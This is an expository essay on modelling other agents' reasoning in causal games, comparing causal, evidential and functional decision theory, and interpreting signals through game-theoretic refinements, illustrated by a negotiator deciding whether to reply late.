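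## Drawing other agents' reasoning into the model and choosing what to vary

The other side may see that the negotiator's reply is late, forecast the delay from her record, hear about her firm's policy, or work through the same problem with the same advice and arrive at the same tactics. In each case her delay correlates with what they do, but for a different reason, and she cannot use every correlation. She needs a model that includes the other side's reasoning, and she must decide which variable in that model she is changing when she imagines replying late.

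### Which arrows to draw

The simplest way to include another agent is to give it an equation, as one would for a physical device. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) treat some agents' decisions as interventions and let the causal model determine what the other agents do. In their example, a car has a distracted human driver, an obstacle detector, and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals. If someone switches the detector off, the assistant gets no signal, the driver does not look up, and the car hits the obstacle. This prediction is right if the driver does not know the detector is off. A driver who knew might have watched the road, but in these equations that knowledge cannot affect the driver's attention.

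To allow for such adjustments, the modeller represents each agent by two variables, its action and the decision rule that produces it. Let A be the negotiator's action and R_A her rule, with an arrow from R_A to A, and let B and R_B be the same for the other side. The modeller then asks four questions about each of the other agents.

| Question about the other agent | Arrows to add if the answer is yes |
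|---|---|
| Does it observe the action before acting? | A → B |
| Does it predict the action beforehand? | R_A → forecast → B |
| Does it know the decision rule when it chooses its own? | R_A → R_B |
| Does it share a cause or an algorithm with the actor? | shared cause → R_A and shared cause → R_B |

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. If the other side has studied the negotiator's record and also sees when her reply arrives, the graph needs both the arrow from A and the arrow through the forecast. What they infer from a late reply is part of their rule R_B, and one late reply doesn't change that rule.

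The arrow to a forecast starts at the rule because a forecaster has to work from something that already exists, such as the negotiator's habits. MacDermott and colleagues give a further reason, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Suppose the predictor adds the million if and only if it expects the agent to take one box, and the agent's rule is to take one box only when the million is missing. If the predictor expects one box, it adds the million and the agent takes both. If it expects two, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. The predictor is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate. The contradiction disappears if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. That is a fact about the agent's rule, so the arrows run from R_A to the forecast,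 then to the contents of the box, then to A, without a loop.

A shared cause produces a fork. If the same consultancy advises both firms, its advice influences both R_A and R_B, and the firms' tactics will match although neither rule affects the other. The same diagram fits two computers running copies of one program, at least on an ordinary understanding of causation, though defenders of functional decision theory would add another arrow.

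It also helps to ask whether the other party adapts at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test because it would keep behaving the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. If the other side makes its offers with pricing software, the negotiator can treat R_B as fixed until someone revises the settings, but should draw arrows into R_B when modelling a longer period.

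### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal framework for such drawings. A causal game is a causal graph with chance, decision and utility variables, in which the decisions have no probabilities until the agents choose their decision rules. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the rule that generates each variable. For a decision, that rule is the agent's decision rule, and for any other variable, it is its probability distribution.

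Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, then decides whether to hire them. The worker gains 5 from being hired and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

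The firm's best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, and the worker's best rule depends on how the firm treats graduates, so the graph has arrows in both directions between the two rule nodes. Agents who respond to each other's rules violate the usual assumption in causal modelling that a model's mechanisms are independent of one another. The graph needs no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who already knows the firm's hiring rule gains nothing from knowing its payoffs.

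Because of the loop, the model may have several solutions. If each agent's rule is a best response to the other's, the solutions are Nash equilibria, and the job market has three kinds. In the first, nobody goes to university and the worker averages 5; in the second, half of the hard workers go and the average is 4; in the third, everybody goes and the average is 3.5. A causal question about the game therefore has one answer for each equilibrium, unless the modeller has a reason to expect a particular one.

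### Interventions before and after the agents choose their rules

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention in a game pre-policy if it comes before the agents choose their rules and post-policy if it comes after. If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, that is a post-policy intervention on the worker's action, and the firm's rule stays the same. In the equilibria where everybody goes, the forced worker still gets the job and averages 3.5. In an equilibrium where nobody goes, the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule may be to reject them, in which case the forced worker averages −1.5.

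Now suppose a lottery decides who goes to university, and the firm knows it. This is a pre-policy intervention on the worker's rule. A degree no longer carries information about temperament, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker averages 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a smaller, two-player game that shows the effect of timing alone. It fits the negotiation if we rename the moves. The other side prepares its offer before seeing whether the negotiator replies late. Each cell gives the negotiator's payoff, then the other side's.

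| | Guarded offer | Generous offer |
|---|---|---|
| Late reply | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Prompt reply | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whichever offer they prepare, replying late gains her 1. They expect this and prepare a guarded offer, so the only equilibrium gives her 2. If she replies promptly on this one occasion, after they have settled on their rule, the offer is still guarded and she gets 1. If she adopts a rule of replying promptly and they know it when they choose, they do better with a generous offer and she gets 3. With U for her payoff,

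E[U | do(A = prompt)] = 1

E[U | do(R_A = always prompt)] = 3.

A prompt reply is thus 1 worse or 1 better than the equilibrium, depending on which node she sets. Both figures are correct, since they are answers to different questions.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game played over repeated rounds. A mouse chooses whether to go left or right on ice, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse learns to go right and finds it in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of rounds. If someone permanently changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the mouse learns to go left and its success rate returns to 70%. If someone makes the same change for a single round, the mouse goes right as usual and its chance of finding the cheese is 30%. Likewise, the negotiator can estimate the value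 of a rule by watching what happens once the other side is used to it, but she needs isolated exceptions to estimate the value of an unexpected action.

Whether a change counts as post-policy depends on the information agents have when they choose their rules. If a firm changes its reply policy years before a negotiation, the change still counts as post-policy for a counterpart who never heard of it.

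### Interventions that only some agents see, and commitment

Real interventions often fall between these cases, because some agents know about them and others do not. Mishra and colleagues let each agent see any subset of the interventions, which they arrange in stages. At each stage they solve the current game, fix the rules of the agents who will see no further interventions, and apply the next set.

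They apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice and Bob get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the lone cooperator −5. Someone raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0 and tells only Alice. Bob still defects, but Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she chooses between them by tossing a coin, the expected total is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−4) = −4.5, compared with −4 before the change, so the more generous reward leaves the players worse off overall. This result depends on Alice not realising that Bob is unaware of the change, so a modeller should also ask what each agent believes the others have seen.

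The same method represents commitment. The negotiator commits herself by fixing R_A, and the commitment helps her only if the other side sees it. In the game above, an open commitment to reply promptly gives her 3, while a secret one gives her 1, less than she gets with no commitment. (The paper gives 2 for the secret commitment, but its own payoffs give 1.) She can do better still with an open commitment to randomise. If she replies late half of the time, the other side expects 0.5 from a guarded offer and 1 from a generous one, so they make the generous offer and she averages 3.5. Her best average is about 3.67, from replying late two-thirds of the time. The other side is then indifferent between the two offers, and the calculation assumes that they choose the generous one.

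Setting R_A in the model represents a rule that she cannot revise, whereas she could still break a rule she had only announced. Once the generous offer is ready, a late reply would bring her 4 instead of 3. If the other side thinks she will then reply late, her promise has no effect on their offer. She could sign a contract that charges her 1.5 for a late reply. This changes her payoffs rather than her rule, but it makes a prompt reply her better option whatever they offer, and if they know about the contract, she again gets 3.

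### CDT, EDT and FDT on the same graph

A mechanised graph also makes it possible to compare decision theories by what they do to it. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is the view that an agent should choose the best output for its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. MacDermott and colleagues define the three theories as follows, where O=o stands for whatever the agent has observed before acting:

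EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]

CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]

FDT: E[U | do(R_A = r)].

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. EDT conditions on the action. The action is evidence about the rule, which influenced the forecast, so EDT favours taking one box. CDT cuts the arrow from the rule to the action, which leaves the forecast unchanged, so it favours taking both. FDT sets the rule, which changes both the action and the forecast, so it favours taking one box.

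FDT's formula does not include what the agent has observed. In the transparent version, an agent who sees a full box and follows EDT or CDT compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. But a 99% accurate predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, so an agent with this rule averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent whose rule is to take only the second box when it is full, and otherwise to take both, averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. FDT compares the rules by these averages and follows the better one even after the agent sees the million. Philosophers call such a theory updateless because it evaluates rules without updating on what the agent has seen.

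In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent knows that its opponent runs the same source code. On an ordinary causal graph, the code is a common cause of both rules, so setting the agent's rule has no effect on the twin's. FDT uses a graph of logical rather than physical causes, in which changing the code's output changes it for both twins. This adds an arrow from the agent's rule, R_A, to the twin's rule, which makes cooperation the better choice.

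Two more theories help separate these ingredients. Updateless CDT intervenes on the rule, as FDT does, but uses ordinary physical causation. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it. The verdicts for transparent Newcomb are for an agent who sees a full box.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
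| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

### Whether to vary the action or the rule

The argument for varying the rule is that other agents often respond to it. A predictor who has studied the negotiator reacts to the way she decides, and a model that varies only her action leaves out that reaction. The complaint that followers of CDT end up poorer in Newcomb's problem also applies to followers of EDT when both boxes are transparent. A page on CDT at LessWrong, an online forum where FDT has many supporters, gives an example from AI. CDT appears to recommend that a language model defect against another instance of itself in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the model knows that most instances choose the same way after similar reasoning.

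One objection to FDT is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical causation. If an engineer edits one twin's copy of the program, we know how to work out what follows. FDT asks what would follow if the program itself gave a different output wherever it runs. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, so this supposition is mathematically impossible, and it is unclear what else should change along with the output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment. According to LessWrong, most of FDT's supporters think a completed theory needs a formal account of such counterfactuals, while Wei Dai, who proposed an early updateless theory, has suspected that an improved version of EDT might be a better foundation. FDT also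 needs a way to decide whether twins' programs that differ by a few lines still count as the same procedure, which the physical facts do not settle.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because little in the table depends on logical causation. Updateless CDT agrees with FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem using only physical causes, which an experimenter could manipulate by randomly assigning decision rules to agents before the predictor makes its forecasts. Logical causation matters only for the twins, and updateless EDT recommends cooperation there without it. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

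Timing is a more serious problem. By the time the agent acts, the predictor has made its forecast and filled the box or left it empty. An intervention on R_A would have to come before the forecast to change it, and the agent can no longer make one that early. CDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes, even if the one-box rule was the better one to adopt beforehand. The case for this advice is strongest when the boxes are transparent, because an agent who sees the million and takes only that box gives up $1,000 without causing any gain in return.

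FDT's supporters reply that an agent who reasons this way will hardly ever see a full box. They hold that she doesn't pick a rule at some separate moment, because her rule is the way she reasons when the time comes. This is a strong argument for wanting to be an agent who takes one box, but it doesn't show that an agent already looking at a full box would lose anything by taking both. The two sides agree on all the payoffs.

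The negotiator can draw her model without resolving the dispute. If the other side has yet to form its expectations and will learn of her policy, changing the policy has ordinary physical effects, which count even under CDT. If the other side has already fixed its offer and will never deal with her again, she should vary only the action under CDT. FDT and CDT recommend different choices only when the other side's response depends on how she decides and is already beyond her causal influence.

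### When others can read the rule

The timing objection doesn't apply if the other player receives the rule itself before acting. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the graph of such a game, an arrow runs directly from R_A to B.

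In their original Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each get −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Suppose they play it in this way, and each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each then gets −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. This is consistent with CDT, because a player's choice of program physically causes the other program's move. However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's rules makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

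Matching texts is also fragile, since one extra space would lead to mutual defection. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Each level above then copies that cooperation. Against this program, a player who submits a program that always defects gets 0 with probability ε and −2 otherwise. The average is −2 + 2ε, which is worse than the −1 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

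A human negotiator cannot hand over her decision procedure. At most she can publish a policy or set up an automatic reply system, and the other side must then trust that what she has shown them is what will run. MacDermott and colleagues expect access to decision procedures to be more common among AI systems, whose code or model weights other agents can copy or inspect. Having a large network's weights is far from knowing what it will do, so it may not count as reading the rule in Tennenholtz's sense.

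### Using one's own inclination as information

So far the input to a rule has been something the agent observes about the world, but she can also observe what she is inclined to do. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim study agents who notice their inclination just before acting on it and then choose an action that may depend on it. They call a rule for choosing this way a counterfactual strategy. Always following the inclination and always ignoring it are both special cases.

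A casino example shows why the inclination can be worth knowing. Gamblers unknowingly choose between two slot machines based on how drunk they are and whether a machine is blinking. The casino knows this pattern and makes the machine that a gambler is drawn to less likely to pay out. If all combinations of drunkenness and blinking are equally common, gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time (the paper's text has 10%, but its payout table gives 15%). An inspector who assigns machines at random finds that each pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. But a gambler who notices which machine attracts her and plays the other one wins 45% of the time. Her inclination depends on the same hidden factors as the payout, so it carries information about the payout that is lost when machines are assigned at random.

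Maiti and colleagues build a Prisoner's Dilemma on the same principle. Each prisoner faces circumstances that are unfavourable with probability 0.6, and has an instinct to cooperate or defect that depends on them. Following their instincts gives the prisoners 0 each in a scenario where they read their circumstances correctly, and about −2.4 each in one where they always misread them. An experimenter who assigned the prisoners' moves would find the same payoffs in both scenarios, and the only equilibrium would be mutual defection, which gives each prisoner −1.9.

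In the scenario where the prisoners misread their circumstances, mutual defection stops being stable once they can use their instincts as information. If one prisoner does the opposite of what instinct suggests while the other keeps defecting, the first gets 0 and the second gets −2.4. The second prisoner then does best by also going against instinct, which gives both 0, and neither can improve on that by switching.

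Having counterfactual strategies available can never hurt a single decision maker, since she can always ignore her inclination, but it can hurt when other agents are involved. In another of their games, player 1 does best with a fixed action if counterfactual strategies are unavailable. Player 2 then follows instinct, and both get 0. If player 1 can also do the opposite of her instinct, that becomes her best option whatever player 2 does. Player 2 responds by abandoning instinct, and both get −1.

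Maiti and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage in which the players choose which kinds of strategy to consider, and player 1 does better by giving up the counterfactual ones. This result depends on their assumption that both players know about such choices. If player 2 follows instinct because they believe player 1 has given up counterfactual strategies, player 1 can secretly use one and get 2 instead of 0. Giving up a kind of strategy is a commitment, like the promise to reply promptly, so it too must be visible to the other player and protected against a later change of mind.

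They also criticise Hammond and colleagues for treating every action as an intervention, which leaves out what an agent would do by instinct, and for assuming that the background causes of different variables are independent. The two scenarios in their Prisoner's Dilemma produce the same causal game if the modeller starts from the payoffs of assigned actions. But a modeller who suspects that instinct matters can add it to a causal game as a chance variable that the agent observes, and include the hidden circumstances as a cause of both the instinct and the payoffs. The criticism is better taken as a warning that modellers may omit these factors than as proof that causal games cannot represent them.

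In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) extend the approach to games with several moves. They tested tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and is known for doing well, in a repeated version of their Prisoner's Dilemma. When both prisoners read their circumstances correctly, tit-for-tat averages −3.56 per round against an opponent who follows instinct, while the opponent averages −0.08. Even constant defection does better, at −2.4. Tit-for-tat reacts to the opponent's last move, but in this game the opponent's moves depend on circumstances that change from round to round.

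They also simulated Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, in which a player's card can affect their body language and, through it, their opponent's intuition. Players who used their intuitions consistently beat players who followed the standard equilibrium strategy. Only the first group was allowed to use this information, so the result is evidence for the value of the information more than for a new kind of rationality. An equilibrium calculated with body language included would use the intuitions too, and would also give players a reason to control what their faces reveal.

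## Predicting how observers will interpret a pending action

To predict the other side's offer, the negotiator must predict what they will infer from a late reply, even if she holds their decision rule fixed and varies only her reply. Economists study such inferences with signalling games, in which one player's action may reveal something only that player knows.

### How a signalling game works

In a signalling game, a sender has a type, which is private information such as patience or financial strength, and a receiver knows only how common each type is. Wolitzky (2024) describes the order of play in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT. The sender learns its type and acts. The receiver sees the action but not the type, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type, and chooses the best response to the updated beliefs. The sender can foresee this response, so each type chooses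 the action with the best outcome for itself after the receiver responds.

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each type's action is best given the observers' response, the response is best given their belief, and the belief follows from what the types actually do, wherever Bayes' rule applies.

Let the negotiator's type be her patience, meaning how well her firm can afford to wait. Suppose 30% of bargainers are patient. Patient bargainers reply late 90% of the time and impatient ones 20% of the time, and the other side knows these figures. When a reply is late,

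P(patient | late) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

When it is prompt, the same calculation gives 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05.

A patient bargainer can hold out for more, so suppose the other side adds $1,000 to its offer for each percentage point of its belief that she is patient. A late reply then brings an extra $66,000 and a prompt one $5,000. Waiting a week typically costs a patient bargainer $20,000 and an impatient one $80,000. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

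| | Patient | Impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Late reply | 66 − 20 = 46 | 66 − 80 = −14 |
| Prompt reply | 5 | 5 |

The patient bargainer should reply late and the impatient one promptly, but they don't always do so because the cost of waiting varies from case to case. Either type gains from replying late whenever waiting costs her less than about $61,000. If that is true of patient bargainers 90% of the time and of impatient ones 20% of the time, their behaviour produces the beliefs that make it worthwhile, so the example is an equilibrium. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private changes in players' payoffs can usually explain apparent randomness in an equilibrium in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* compares these changes to moods.

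### What changes when a coin decides

Now suppose a coin toss forces the negotiator to reply late. The toss has nothing to do with her patience, so the probability that she is patient stays at 0.3. The other side's belief depends on whether they know about the toss.

| What produces the late reply | Other side's belief that she is patient | Actual share of patient bargainers among those replying late |
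|---|---|---|
| The bargainer's own choice | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A hidden coin | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| A public coin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If a coin flip decides when to reply and the other side doesn't know this, it makes its usual inference from the timing and gets it wrong. When the flip is public, the other side has nothing to infer and adds $30,000 whether the reply is late or prompt. The lottery for university places in Hammond and colleagues' job market was public in the same way. Experiments that compare responses to imposed and chosen actions test whether real observers draw this distinction.

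Observers may also suspect, without being sure, that chance determined the action. Suppose they think a mail server fault delays a tenth of all replies, regardless of the bargainer's type. A patient bargainer's reply is then late with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and an impatient one's with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a late reply raises their belief that the bargainer is patient to only 0.58. A negotiator who wants her delay to look deliberate should therefore consider how reliable observers think her mail server is.

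### What a causal account has to include

The late reply causes the other side to think the negotiator is more patient, which leads to a better offer, even though it doesn't change how patient she is. Under CDT, she should count every causal consequence of her action, including this change in belief. If she held the belief fixed at 0.3, she would count only the direct effect of delaying, a loss of $20,000 for a patient bargainer or $80,000 for an impatient one, and neither type would delay. When the change in belief is included, a patient bargainer gains about $41,000 by delaying and an impatient one loses about $19,000.

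Hennessy and Chemla (2022), in *Signaling, Instrumentation, and CFO Decision-Making*, contrast two cases that look alike in the data. Sick people go to hospital more often than healthy people, but staying away would not make them better. Strong firms make different financial choices from weak ones, and a weak firm can raise its share price by copying those choices because investors respond to them. They conclude that a finance director's choice affects the share price partly through what investors infer from it.

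Skyrms's formula for CDT separates what an act can change from what it cannot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, K covers the factors the act cannot influence, and a second sum covers those it can influence, C:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, a) × utility(C, K, a).

The negotiator's type belongs in K and the other side's belief about it belongs in C. The distinction matters most when she does not know her own type. Suppose she has yet to find out whether her board is patient, but an influence she cannot notice makes her choice as good evidence about her type as other bargainers' choices are about theirs. CDT uses 0.3 as the probability that her board is patient and 0.66 as the probability the other side will assign to this after a late reply. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62, so a late reply is worth 66 − 62 = 4, slightly less than the 5 from a prompt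 one. EDT also treats the late reply as evidence that the board is patient, which lowers the expected cost to about 40. EDT therefore recommends the late reply, which is now worth about 25.

An agent who treats her own action as exogenous still leaves the arrow from her type to her action in place in the other side's model. If she deleted it there too, she would be predicting how the other side would react if they knew a coin flip had chosen her action.

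### When nobody expected the action

Bayes' rule works in the example because both types sometimes reply late. If neither ever did, the formula would give 0/0 and would not restrict what the other side could believe after a late reply. That belief would still matter, because the expected reaction to a late reply may deter both types from sending one.

In the job market example, the equilibrium where every worker goes to university depends on the firm's belief about non-graduates, whom it never meets. Even lazy workers go because the firm would hire a non-graduate with a probability of at most 3/5. With the payoffs of Hammond and colleagues, turning down a non-graduate makes sense only if the firm thinks that person has at most a 1/3 chance of being hard-working, even though half of all workers are.

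Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) requires a model to state what players believe at every point where they might have to move, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. Each decision must then be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. This rules out threats that no belief could justify, but it leaves open which beliefs are reasonable.

One way to choose observers' beliefs after an unexpected action is to treat the action as a slip. Reinhard Selten introduced this approach in work that included *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1974). As Weibull summarizes it in *Lecture 4* (2015), players have trembling hands and know it, so very rarely someone does something they did not intend. Every action then has some small probability, and Bayes' rule applies again. The modeller calculates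 the beliefs and takes their limit as the probability of a slip shrinks to zero. Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition uses a similar limit.

Suppose all bargainers have always replied promptly, and the other side adds $30,000 for everyone. To keep things simple, let a week's delay now always cost a patient bargainer $20,000 and an impatient one $80,000. If both types slip equally often, a late reply leaves the belief at 0.3. If impatient bargainers slip k times as often as patient ones, it becomes

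0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7k),

which is about 0.04 when k is 10 and 0.81 when k is 0.1. By choosing k, a modeller can justify any belief at all, so in a signalling game trembles do little more than restate the problem. Roger Myerson's refinement of 1978 adds the assumption that players make costly mistakes much less often than cheap ones. On that assumption even a slip is some evidence of patience here, since the delay costs an impatient bargainer four times as much.

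The approach has a further difficulty in larger games. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that an observer can derive beliefs from trembles and satisfy the consistency condition even if no single conjecture about the opponents' strategies would justify those beliefs. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that such a conjecture always exists.

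### Reading the action as deliberate

The other side could instead ask who would have had a reason to reply late. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test called the intuitive criterion. The observer compares each type's equilibrium payoff with the most that type could get from the unexpected action, across all responses that make sense under some belief. If even the most favourable response would leave a type worse off, the observer should assign that type zero probability. The equilibrium fails the test if some remaining type would then gain by taking the action.

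If everyone replies promptly, each bargainer gets $30,000. An impatient bargainer who replies late can get at most $100,000 − $80,000 = $20,000, so she has no reason to delay. A patient bargainer could get as much as $100,000 − $20,000 = $80,000, so the other side should conclude that a late reply comes from a patient bargainer. But then patient bargainers will reply late, and the equilibrium in which everyone replies promptly fails.

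A patient negotiator's best choice therefore depends on how the other side interprets a late reply. If they take it as a slip that either type might have made, she gets 30 − 20 = 10, which is less than the 30 she would get by replying promptly. If they take it as deliberate, she gets 80. If she assigns probability m to their taking it as deliberate, she should delay when 10 + 70m > 30, or when m is above 2/7 (about 29%).

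The intuitive criterion can also be used to work out how long a delay should need to be to show that a bargainer is patient. Suppose the cost of waiting rises by the same amount each day. An impatient bargainer's cost reaches $100,000 after 8.75 days, so she would not wait longer, however well the other side responded. In some equilibria, the other side remains unconvinced until a later day, up to the 35th, when a patient bargainer's cost would also reach $100,000. The criterion removes all but the equilibrium with the shortest delay, since any wait of more than 8.75 days already identifies her as patient. Wolitzky gives the general argument for Michael Spence's 1974 model of education as a signal, and notes that the criterion also removes every equilibrium in which the types behave alike. With three or more types, it no longer removes them all, because a middle type who deviates may be able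 to prove that she isn't the lowest but cannot count on the response reserved for the highest.

In the same year, Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed a stricter test, now known as D1, which handles any number of types in Spence's model. Under D1, observers attribute the unexpected action to whichever type would gain from it under a wider range of responses. Stricter tests do not always lead to better outcomes. In the job market, a lazy worker gains from skipping university if the chance of being hired without a degree is above 3/5, while a hard worker gains only if it is above 4/5. Under D1, the firm therefore assumes that a non-graduate is lazy, which supports the equilibrium in which everyone pays for a degree that reveals nothing about them.

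The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion amounts to an unspoken speech: "I am replying late, and you should believe I'm patient, because otherwise I'd have no reason to." Joseph Stiglitz is associated with the objection that if players can make such speeches, the speeches and the inferences from them belong in the game. The objection has force because once everyone accepts that late replies come from patient bargainers, observers also draw an inference from a prompt reply, and the payoffs that the argument compared with those from replying late no longer apply.

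Wolitzky describes several approaches that avoid the objection because no action is completely unexpected. In one, the observer sees actions imperfectly, so any action they think they saw could have been a different one. In another, the players are still learning the game and occasionally try every action, so observers interpret an unusual action by what it meant when people tried it before.

A third approach assumes that observing an action takes effort. In Cho and Kreps's example, a man chooses beer or quiche for breakfast in front of an onlooker who wants to fight him only if he is weak, as one man in ten is. Strong men prefer beer, but in one equilibrium every man eats quiche because the onlooker would challenge anyone who drank beer. Denti showed in 2021 that this equilibrium disappears if watching takes even a little effort. When no one ever orders beer, the onlooker has no reason to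 watch for it, so his threat no longer deters strong men from ordering it.

### When the action reveals a plan

An observer can also infer from an unexpected action what someone intends to do next. Game theorists call this forward induction, and its standard example involves no difference in types. Suppose the negotiator can accept a standing offer, which is worth 2 to each side, or reject it. If she rejects it, each side simultaneously proposes either her draft contract or the other side's, and they reach a deal only if both propose the same draft. Each cell gives her payoff, then the other side's.

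| | They put forward her draft | They put forward their draft |
|---|---|---|
| She puts forward her draft | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| She puts forward their draft | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both sides expect that if talks reached this stage, they would settle on the other side's draft, which would give her 1. Everyone therefore expects her to accept the offer of 2, but she rejects it.

If they think she rejected by mistake, they learn nothing about her next move. They will put forward their own draft, so she can get at most 1 and should have accepted. If they think she rejected on purpose, they will reason that nobody gives up a certain 2 to get 1. They will conclude that she is hoping for 3 and will put forward her own draft. Their best response is then to match it, which means she was right to reject.

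The rejection has the higher expected value only if the probability that they will match her draft is above 2/3, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. To apply CDT, she has to predict how these particular observers will react. The reading a good theorist would recommend to them is only part of the evidence for that prediction, and CDT does not determine which reading is correct.

In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) describe the readings as differing in how people revise their beliefs. A player strongly believes something if she believes it at the start and keeps believing it until the evidence rules it out. An observer who strongly believes that the negotiator is rational will look for a purpose behind the rejection. Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive the intuitive criterion from the same idea by adding a strong belief in the behaviour the equilibrium predicts.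 They do not present any version of forward induction as the right one.

The case for treating surprises as mistakes is that it lets people plan ahead. Each player assumes that everyone will be rational from now on, whatever has happened so far, and works backwards from the end of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this acceptable after one observed deviation but less so when deviations are frequent or systematic. The same seems true of negotiations, where a counterpart can dismiss one strange email as a slip but would normally look for a reason after the third. An action is also harder to dismiss as a mistake when the person stands to lose a lot by taking it, so turning down a signed offer is much less likely to look accidental than replying late.

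### Observers who reason only a few steps

The observers in these games reason without limit, but real people seem to stop early. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, but many players chose numbers near 33, which is two-thirds of 50, or near 22, which is two-thirds of 33. Players near 33 seemed to assume that the others would pick at random, and players near 22 seemed to assume that the others would pick about 33.

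Level-k models describe people by the number of steps of reasoning they take about each other. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. For example, a four-day delay might cost a patient bargainer about $11,000 and an impatient one about $46,000. If level-0 bargainers do whatever is convenient, the patient ones reply late and the impatient ones reply promptly.

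| Level | Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bargainer | Patient ones reply late, impatient ones promptly |
| 1 | Observer | Takes late repliers for patient; adds $100,000 if late, nothing if prompt |
| 2 | Bargainer | Both types reply late |
| 3 | Observer | Learns nothing from a late reply; adds $30,000 if late, nothing if prompt |
| 4 | Bargainer | Patient ones reply late, impatient ones promptly |

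At level 2 the impatient bargainer joins in because 100 − 46 = 54 is better than nothing. At level 3 a prompt reply is unexpected, and under the table's assumptions, observers attribute it to impatience. At level 4 she stops, because 30 − 46 = −16 is a loss. Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the pattern repeats, and reasoning through more levels never brings the players to a stable answer.

An impatient negotiator therefore needs to know how many steps of reasoning her counterparts actually take, not how many a perfect reasoner would take. If she thinks a share w of them reason at level 1 and the rest at level 3, she should delay when 100w + 30(1 − w) exceeds 46, which happens when more than about 23% are level 1. A patient negotiator doesn't need to know this, because replying late is better for her against both types.

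The weak point of these models is level 0, because a different guess about what people do without thinking changes the predictions for every level above it. If level-0 bargainers replied late at random, whatever their type, a level-1 observer would learn nothing from a late reply. Using the models also requires evidence on how many people are at each level, and a person's level may rise with experience or with the stakes.

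### Where to stop modelling the other side's model

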